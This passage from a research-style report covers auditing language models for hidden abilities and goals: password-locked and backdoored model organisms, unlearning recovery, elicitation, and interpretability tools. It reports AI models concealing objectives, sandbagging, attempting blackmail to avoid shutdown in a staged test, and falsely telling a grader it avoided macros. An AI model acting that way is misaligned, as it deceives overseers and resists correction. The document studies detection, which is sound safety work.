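If fine-tuning had added the password unit, subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones would reveal it as twenty new weights and a threshold. Comparing activations would not reveal it, because the two networks would behave identically on almost every input. In a language model, fine-tuning often changes millions of weights slightly, so researchers would also have to interpret the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) suggest decomposing it in the same way as the weights themselves, but they have not tested this.

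### Mechanisms that never run, or not by themselves

Even after finding a mechanism, an auditor may not know whether it can run. If bit 7 is always the opposite of bit 3, the password unit can never fire. In a language model, a unit's inputs come from earlier layers, so the auditor has to determine whether any prompt could produce the right combination. With 20 free bits, the auditor can try every combination. But if those bits are the results of 20 tests on a 300-bit input, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs to try, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No known shortcut works for every set of tests, so the auditor may have no practical way to work out whether the unit can fire, even though the weights determine the answer.

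Mechanisms can also depend on one another. Turner and colleagues studied a feature that was strongly active on line breaks in certain blocks of code. Its direct connection from the line-break token was weak. Its largest positive connections came from positions in the text, but these were nearly irrelevant because signals arriving through attention canceled them. Attention also detected that the text was code, and negative connections from other white-space tokens kept the feature from becoming strongly active on those tokens. Someone who read only the largest direct weights would misunderstand when the feature fires.

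An auditor can force the password unit on during an ordinary input and see whether the network outputs the password. This tests the route from the unit to the output, but not whether any input would turn the unit on.

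## Bringing out capabilities by prompting, steering and fine-tuning

An auditor who cannot find an ability in a model's activations or weights can try to make the model use it, which researchers call elicitation. The auditor may write a better prompt, steer the model by adding a direction to its activations, or fine-tune it. If the model then succeeds, it clearly has the ability afterwards, but the prompt, steering or fine-tuning may have supplied it.

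*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. For example, asking a model to imitate a professional translator may bring out its French, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt provides the French. A capability that the model possesses is hidden from an auditor who does not know a reasonable prompt that brings it out. The definition leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning brings out, which anyone with access to the weights could also exploit.

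### Small blue circles

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that, for part of training, a model could do something that an ordinary prompt did not bring out. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. At intervals during training, they prompted the models for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen, and checked the results with a separate classifier.

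They made the request in three ways. An ordinary prompt specified the size and color as numbers. Steering added or subtracted the model's internal component for a concept such as blue. Overprompting exaggerated the color, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). In some of the five training runs, the ordinary prompt worked almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and in the others it failed. Steering and overprompting worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

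Steering failed on versions of the model from before that point, so steering alone did not make the circle blue. The researchers also inserted the part of a finished model that processes the request into earlier versions. These began to produce small blue circles at about the same stage of training as the steered models. The last 2,000 steps therefore seem to have taught the model mainly to connect the request with something it could already draw.

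The toy setting had a few simple properties and no language model. Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces, where the missing combination was a woman wearing a hat. Steering reliably produced this combination within two million training steps, but ordinary prompts did not. They caution that many real concepts are hierarchical or relational, unlike size and color.

### Password-locked models

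To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need a language model with a hidden ability of known strength. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a full solution contains more information than a one-letter answer and is harder to memorise. Training on one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

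One example solution can't teach a model to program, but it can show it which of its abilities to use. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a learner that has to choose among m equally likely rules. An example that fits only one rule removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or 10 bits for 1,024 rules, however short the answer is. Similarly, "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both true responses to "What is 2 + 2?" One example shows which kind of response the user wants, but the model must already be able to add.

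Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. An older model, Llama 7B, often produced wrong solutions, and training on them left the locked models short of their full performance no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces those that score well, recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. An auditor could face the same difficulty with an ability that exceeds anything people can demonstrate.

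Natural abilities may be harder to bring out than locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their locked models to imitate, when given the password, a separate copy trained to do the task well. This may have made the good behavior unusually easy to recover. Small models that they locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those they locked later, though still not many. They made no special effort to stop other prompts from unlocking the models, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often prompting would fail.

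### Facts that survive unlearning

Developers sometimes try to delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which they call unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden:

1. Collect 785 unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them.
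2. Fine-tune the model on 628 of the facts.
3. Test it on the other 157.

One such fact might be that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. The model can't work out from the dates of other events whether the year was 1948 or 1949. If it can give the right year after step 2, without having seen it during fine-tuning, the information must have already been in its weights. Fine-tuning on some of the facts apparently reversed a general tendency to withhold such facts.

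Deeb and Roger measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after step 2 / accuracy of the original model after step 2

The researchers tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in its main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had left its other knowledge largely intact. Some of this comes from guessing, because the questions were multiple-choice. As a control, they gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. That model scored at most 31.2% on birthdays left out of the fine-tuning, against 25% for guessing among four answers, so the fine-tuning itself had taught it almost nothing about them.

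An auditor examining activations could have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. One of the methods, RMU, disturbs the activations that dangerous topics produce. Deeb and Roger point out that linear probes do badly on models after RMU, yet jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, can still extract the knowledge. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another method in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*. Rephrasing the questions or adding five worked examples could raise accuracy more than tenfold, and fine-tuning on unrelated text restored almost all of the original performance.

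Failing to recover a fact is weaker evidence that it is gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test is also difficult to apply to skills, because it is hard to divide a skill like programming into two halves so that practising one doesn't help with the other.

### Models that never learned the facts

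Knowledge that was never in the training data should be much harder to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to biological threats removed. Their stronger filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the others on general knowledge but much worse on questions related to biological weapons.

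The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the topic, over 10,000 steps, but the filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning it. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not improve their answers. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. Unrelated text can't teach biology, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge in their weights.

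On the original test of this knowledge, always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. These tests still cover factual knowledge and not the practical work of making a weapon.

The filtered models could still use the information when the prompt contained it. They lacked the facts but could read about biology and answer questions. An auditor who establishes that a model's weights lack some knowledge therefore also has to consider what the model could do with a search engine.

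### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers disagree about how much of a reasoning model's ability comes from its latest stage of training. The model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This greatly improves the model's results, but the base model might already have been able to solve the problems, just not reliably.

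Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can make a model more likely to solve problems when it gets one attempt at each, but less likely when it gets many. In the invented example below, training has made the model reliable on one of two problems and unable to solve the other.

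| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small mathematics model. Training had corrected the model's usual answer to 29 school-level problems, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

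Repeated attempts might succeed by luck, especially in mathematics, where a wrong argument can reach the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program had to pass every test.

Pass@k still depends on how many attempts are allowed, since even random typing would solve every problem given enough of them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the simple steps of a solution more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all 30 about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises the per-step rate to 95%, it will succeed about once in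 five. The base model could already do each step more often than not, but nobody would have seen it solve the whole problem. Whether training created this ability or revealed it is partly a matter of definition, and an auditor can avoid the question by stating the number of attempts.

Some training extends what a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the base model's limit, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families. The teacher supplied new information, so the result is compatible with the finding that ordinary reinforcement learning adds little. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026)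 argues on similar grounds that no training method is inherently a way of eliciting capabilities or of creating them. Reinforcement learning can create capabilities when combined with search, interaction or new information that changes what the model can reach.

### Steering a base model towards its reasoning counterpart

If reinforcement learning only selects among existing abilities, a small intervention on the base model should recover most of the improvement. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this in three steps:

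1. They trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 entries stood for kinds of reasoning step.
2. For each kind, they found a direction that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's choice of next token.
3. They ran the two models side by side. Where the models disagreed about the next token, the autoencoder identified the kind of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the researchers added the corresponding direction to the base model.

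The table compares two reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. One was trained with reinforcement learning and the other with distillation, which here means imitating a stronger model's written solutions.

| Training | Test | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | School problems | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
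| Reinforcement learning | Competition problems | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | School problems | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Distillation | Competition problems | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across all models, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, and 11% when it was trained by distillation. Random directions made the base model worse than no steering, so the learned directions mattered. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Yue and colleagues similarly found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let models solve new problems. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distillation could instead mean that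 the search for directions failed. The reasoning model also ran throughout the experiment, so the steered model was not working alone.

An experiment without a second model gives stronger evidence that the ability was already there. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks and the second was "Okay". This raised its accuracy on competition problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two tokens contain no mathematics and no instruction to reason, and the weights stayed the same.

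The effect came from the training data, where "Okay" opened 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in one stage. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that stage's data and retrained the model. When they made its responses begin with "Chicken", it solved 37% of the problems, against 2% for a model trained on the original data. "Chicken" now worked something like a password, although the researchers had only changed a word in ordinary training text.

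A fixed opening does not account for all of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter base model on 120 harder competition problems, where reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%. They then let the base model write the response but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at only about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%. Using the base model's own first choice at such positions, after the same opening, gave 14.7%.

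The trained model supplied four per cent of the tokens, or roughly 250 in an average response of about 6,200. Those tokens can carry far more information than a two-token opening. The experiment shows that the base model could carry out most of a solution once something else had made certain choices, but not that it could have learned to make those choices from a few examples.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features related to reasoning that were not appreciably active early in reinforcement learning and became active by the end. It concludes that training built the corresponding behaviors from scratch. But a feature can be inactive because the prompt doesn't trigger it, even if the model is already capable of the behavior. To rule this out, the researchers would need to try to elicit the behaviors from early versions of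 the model, for example with a suitable opening.

For small open models, the evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning selects capabilities the model already has rather than creating new ones. This evidence is clearer for easy problems than for hard ones. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what much longer training does to the strongest models.

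### Telling revealing from teaching

An auditor who fine-tunes a model can look at how much it had to learn from the examples. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. EDL estimates, in bits, how much generally useful information the model absorbed. In the hypothetical case below, two models start with the same error and both end with an error of 1 bit.

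| Model | Error on each new example, in bits | EDL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 bits |
| B | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 28 bits |

Model A needed only one example, which suggests that it already had the ability. Model B improved gradually, as if it were learning something new. Tests run only before and after training would not distinguish the two models. The number of examples a model needs depends on the training method, so an auditor should train both models the same way.

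A model may also improve quickly because it learns the format of the answers. A model that can do arithmetic but does not write "The answer is" will appear to learn arithmetic after a few examples teach it the phrase. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that much of the benefit of short training came from learning the format, although 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% under lenient marking. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

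If a model improves on items outside its training examples, and the examples could not have helped with those items, the improvement is good evidence that training revealed a capability the model already had. Recalling unrelated dates meets this condition, but multiplication doesn't, because a model can learn the method from some problems and apply it to others. When a task consists of many unrelated facts, a rough check is to compare how many facts the examples cover with how many the model knows. If there are 50 facts and each example contains one at random, a learner needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. A model that knows nearly all 50 after ten examples can't have learned most of them from those examples.

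For skills, where transfer is ambiguous, the best check is to give the same training to a model that lacks the ability. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, show that the amount of training matters for such a comparison. They trained only a fraction p of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a behavior, and measured

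R = score after training a fraction p / score after training all of them

In a large search, other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviors. Training all the parameters removed the difference, because the model then learned all three behaviors.

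In a separate experiment, ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish five model organisms with hidden behaviors from controls without them, while limited fine-tuning succeeded. Fine-tuning gave less clear results when the researchers had no control models and compared behaviors within each model organism. One organism had a hidden tendency to leave tasks unfinished, but fine-tuning 5% of its parameters did not easily bring that behavior back.

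These tests measure propensities rather than abilities, since any of the models is able to write an angry reply. Kane and colleagues have not shown that the method works equally well for abilities, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. An auditor can use the method without knowing what prompt triggers a behavior, but someone still has to think of the behavior to write examples of it.

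## What an audit shows when it finds something

An auditor who reads a model's activations may find signs of a behavior nobody had thought to test for. Researchers have found signs of hidden goals, unspoken suspicions and cheating this way. But concluding from an active feature that a model has a goal, a belief or an ability takes several inferences, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

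### From an active feature to a goal

Suppose a feature labeled "deception" is active while a model writes code for a user. The auditor can conclude that the model has a lasting aim of deceiving users only if every premise in the table is true.

| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The label is right | The feature responds to any kind of fiction |
| The model uses the feature | Later layers ignore it on this prompt |
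| The feature belongs to the proposition "deceive the user" | The model is representing "do not deceive the user" |
| The model treats that proposition as a goal | The model is only working out what would happen if it deceived the user |
| The goal extends beyond this prompt | The user asked the model to play a con artist |

An auditor can check a feature's label by looking at other texts that activate the feature, and can check whether the model uses the feature by removing it. Neither check establishes what role the feature plays. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active whether the model plans to kill humans or follows a rule against killing them. He adds that even a complete proposition is not enough, since believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

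To infer that the model has an ability, the auditor has to show that the feature contributes to a successful computation, and not only to recognising the topic.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) reports results from the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation disposes a model to say. The lens found "fake" in three different situations. Claude Opus 4.5 was reading invented search results and had apparently recognised them as an attempt to manipulate it, so the word reflected someone else's deception. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a software bug and was deciding to make one up, so the word reflected the model's own deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading a staged scenario and seemed to suspect a test, so the word reflected the researchers' fiction. An auditor who only counted occurrences of "fake" would have missed these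 differences.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

To test whether auditors can infer a model's goal from internal evidence, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

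Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed despite extensive efforts. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, revealed features that were active when the model's computation involved its objective, even on innocuous questions. It also helped to have the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to conceal the objective only when writing as the assistant.

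The successful teams had both weights and data, so their success does not show how much each contributed. Later experiments with AI agents as auditors provide some evidence. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to solving the game. A single agent solved it 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents reduced this problem and raised the success rate to 42%.

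The two tools may have done similar work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on text that did not include them. They suggest that the first autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents. An auditor of a real model may have no such documents to find.

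Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a hidden objective similar to the original model's. They also trained it to resist questioning, until having it write the user's turn no longer exposed the objective. They then examined the 20 most active features in an autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents describing reward-model biases. One feature was active when the model exploited several unrelated biases, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films. It was also active on the documents, so the model had apparently connected its habits with the documents' descriptions of reward models.

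In the original Llama, however, the same feature was active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who labeled it from ordinary text might have called it "technical writing" and not investigated further. Sheshadri and colleagues did not ask teams to audit the copy, and do not know whether the feature would have helped them do so.

### What the Jacobian lens found in two model organisms

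Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model from the auditing game. They read it at the start of the model's responses to neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", prompts that triggered a bias, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, an older method, even in the model with the objective.

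This is a clear difference between the two models, but the researchers knew which words to look for. In their examples, "reward" and "bias" appeared among more ordinary words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know to look for them might have missed them. The words are also consistent with a belief rather than a goal. A model that had learned about biased reward models without acquiring the goal of exploiting them might produce the same reading.

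A second model organism shows that this is a real possibility. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about ways of cheating on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on such tasks until it cheated often. They then gave it safety training that only partly removed the resulting misbehavior. Gurnee and colleagues examined a version from each stage on 40 ordinary coding prompts. They made each response begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the lens's top ten.

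A clean model produced essentially none of these words. The version trained only on the documents produced many, even on a simple request for a program to check credit-card numbers, although reinforcement learning had not yet rewarded it for cheating. The count rose further after reinforcement learning and fell somewhat after safety training. An auditor who saw only the words could not tell whether the model had only read about cheating or had also adopted it as a goal. A better test would be to remove the corresponding directions and check whether the model cheated less.

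Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to screen for misalignment. A screening test also needs a low rate of false alarms, which a comparison with one clean model cannot establish. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a hidden goal, and that a sign appears in 90% of those models and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 models, the sign would appear in 90 with a hidden goal and 495 without one. A model that showed the sign would have only about a 15% chance of having a hidden goal, which would justify a closer investigation but not the conclusion that it has one.

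### Removing the suspicion of a test

The blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides stronger evidence because the researchers changed the activations. In the staged scenario, an assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. But the lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model did not attempt blackmail.

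The model might have declined because blackmail is wrong or because the scenario looked like a test. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 tokens related to tests and fiction, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation". They removed the directions for these tokens at every position, across a range of layers. They ran each of six versions of the prompt 30 times with the directions intact and 30 times without them.

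| Behavior | Intact model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| States in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The result shows that the model used these directions, and that its suspicion was one reason for its good behavior. An auditor who looked only at the intact model's behavior would have missed a propensity to blackmail. But the model still declined in most runs without the directions, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever the circumstances.

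The result's implications for ordinary use are much less clear. The 7% figure describes an altered model in a situation designed to provoke blackmail, and few users give an assistant both a threat to its existence and a secret to exploit. Removing directions for words such as "scenario" may have affected how the model reasons about consequences, as well as its belief that it was in a test. Removing 28 unrelated directions would help show how much of the change came from general disruption. The score of zero also doesn't prove that the intact model would never attempt blackmail in this scenario. If the runs were independent, zero attempts in 180 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

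### Natural language autoencoders in real audits

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. The descriptions often contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to form hypotheses to test by other means.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples,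 in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is unusually good confirmation because it did not depend on any method of reading activations.

In a second case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Some descriptions of its activations referred to deception, which could easily have led to a false accusation that it had planned to mislead the user. But these references appeared only where the model gave its answer, not in the tokens before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive. An attribution graph, which traces how features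 influence one another, supported this explanation. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and this answer influenced its response more than the tool's result did.

In a similar case, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which described the tool's output as private. A word related to concealment may reflect the model's instructions rather than its intentions.

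Anthropic also used the method in its later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, and the system card released with the model includes an example. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and wrote a line of code stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, the line was a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone reading the code could see that the line was false, so the internal evidence was useful mainly for suggesting a motive.

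The researchers also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description of any of them indicated that the model believed it was in a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive behavior while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

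Counting a response as test-aware when the description of just one token in 50 indicates that the model believes it is being tested makes false alarms more likely. If each description had a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly indicating this belief, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware by error alone. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such errors do not explain the main result. The rates also changed in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, and tended to fall when they made prompts more realistic.

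Two of the 50 internal coding conversations examined also counted as test-aware. Both were about designing tests, so the method had probably detected that topic rather than any belief by the model that it was being tested. But in the blackmail test, the model stated its awareness openly more often than the method detected it, largely because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare tests.

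### Scores on auditing benchmarks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often a tool leads an auditor to the right answer, which case studies do not show. They gave AI agents the model from the auditing game, and an agent won if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited the biases of reward models. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones, but the scores are not directly comparable because the agents from 2025 and 2026 used different models and software.

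| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and training data | All succeeded |
| One human team | Prompts only | Failed |
| Agents, 2025 | Prompts, training data and interpretability tools | 13% singly, 42% with findings pooled |
| Agents, 2026 | Natural language autoencoder, no training data | 12–15% |
| Agents, 2026 | No natural language autoencoder, no training data | Under 3% |

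In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

The gain was limited. Agents with the new tool still failed in at least 85% of runs, and the tool did not help them find significantly more of the model's habits. The gain also depended on the layer. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The tool began as a copy of the model under audit, so its descriptions may also have drawn on what it had already learned about the biases.

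Internal tools helped less in a larger benchmark. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many passages for the target to continue, without looking inside the target. Internal tools mainly helped with models that had learned their behavior from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

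The agent's use of the evidence was part of the difficulty. Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them alone, but the agent used the tools too little, could not separate the clues from noise, or failed to infer the right hypothesis from them. A tool's ability to detect a feature therefore poorly predicts how much the tool will improve an audit.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

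Researchers can score an auditor only if they know the right answer, so they rely on model organisms with implanted traits. The training that implants a trait may also make it unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts.
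2. Average the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.
3. Translate these differences into words, and add them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

The resulting text resembled the fine-tuning data. One model fine-tuned to express a love of cats wrote about "cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent given these results and five exchanges with the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

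Minder and colleagues think that the models had overfitted. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the error on all of them. When the researchers removed the difference, the three models they examined did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two did better on ordinary text. Training a model to be a good assistant, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples made the traces much weaker, although in one model it also weakened the trait.

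Building model organisms from more varied data has not proved a reliable remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the training method greatly affected how easily four interpretability methods, including the Jacobian lens, could detect the quirk. In eight comparisons using a question-answering decoder, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and had little effect in the other four.

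Quirks were also harder to find when they were worked into a stage of the model's original training instead of added afterwards, or when a new model learned them by imitating an existing organism from a different model family. The decoder identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the imitators, compared with 41.1% in organisms trained directly. These models had only about 1 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

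The objection weakens the Jacobian lens results on the hidden-objective and cheating models, since both models had been trained on documents about the behavior the researchers were looking for. The *AuditBench* results also support the objection, because internal tools did best on models trained on documents. The objection is less serious for methods that read a single model than for those that compare a model with its original. But this helps auditors little, because Szablewski and colleagues found that the methods generally worked better with an original model for comparison, which many real audits lack.

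The objection does not apply to the blackmail test or the replies in Russian, because nobody had deliberately implanted those behaviors. But in these cases the researchers had no list of the model's actual propensities, so they cannot know how many others their tools missed.

### Propensities and capabilities

Nearly all these successes concern what a model tends to do or believes, not what it can do. The blackmail test showed that the model was willing to write a threatening email, but nobody doubted that it could. Propensities may be easier to detect because they can affect activations on many prompts. For example, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the hidden-objective model was doing arithmetic. An ability that no prompt has elicited may have no active features to find.

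Auditors did worse in a game about hidden abilities than in the hidden-objective game. Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) had one team fine-tune five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team studied the models' behavior, internal workings and response to further training, but could not reliably identify the underperforming ones. The two games used different models and auditors, so the contrast is only suggestive.

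Internal evidence can sometimes reveal an ability. When Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged tool, the attribution graph showed that the model had worked out 491 itself. But an auditor could have confirmed this more easily by taking the tool away and asking for the answer.

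## What an audit shows when it finds nothing

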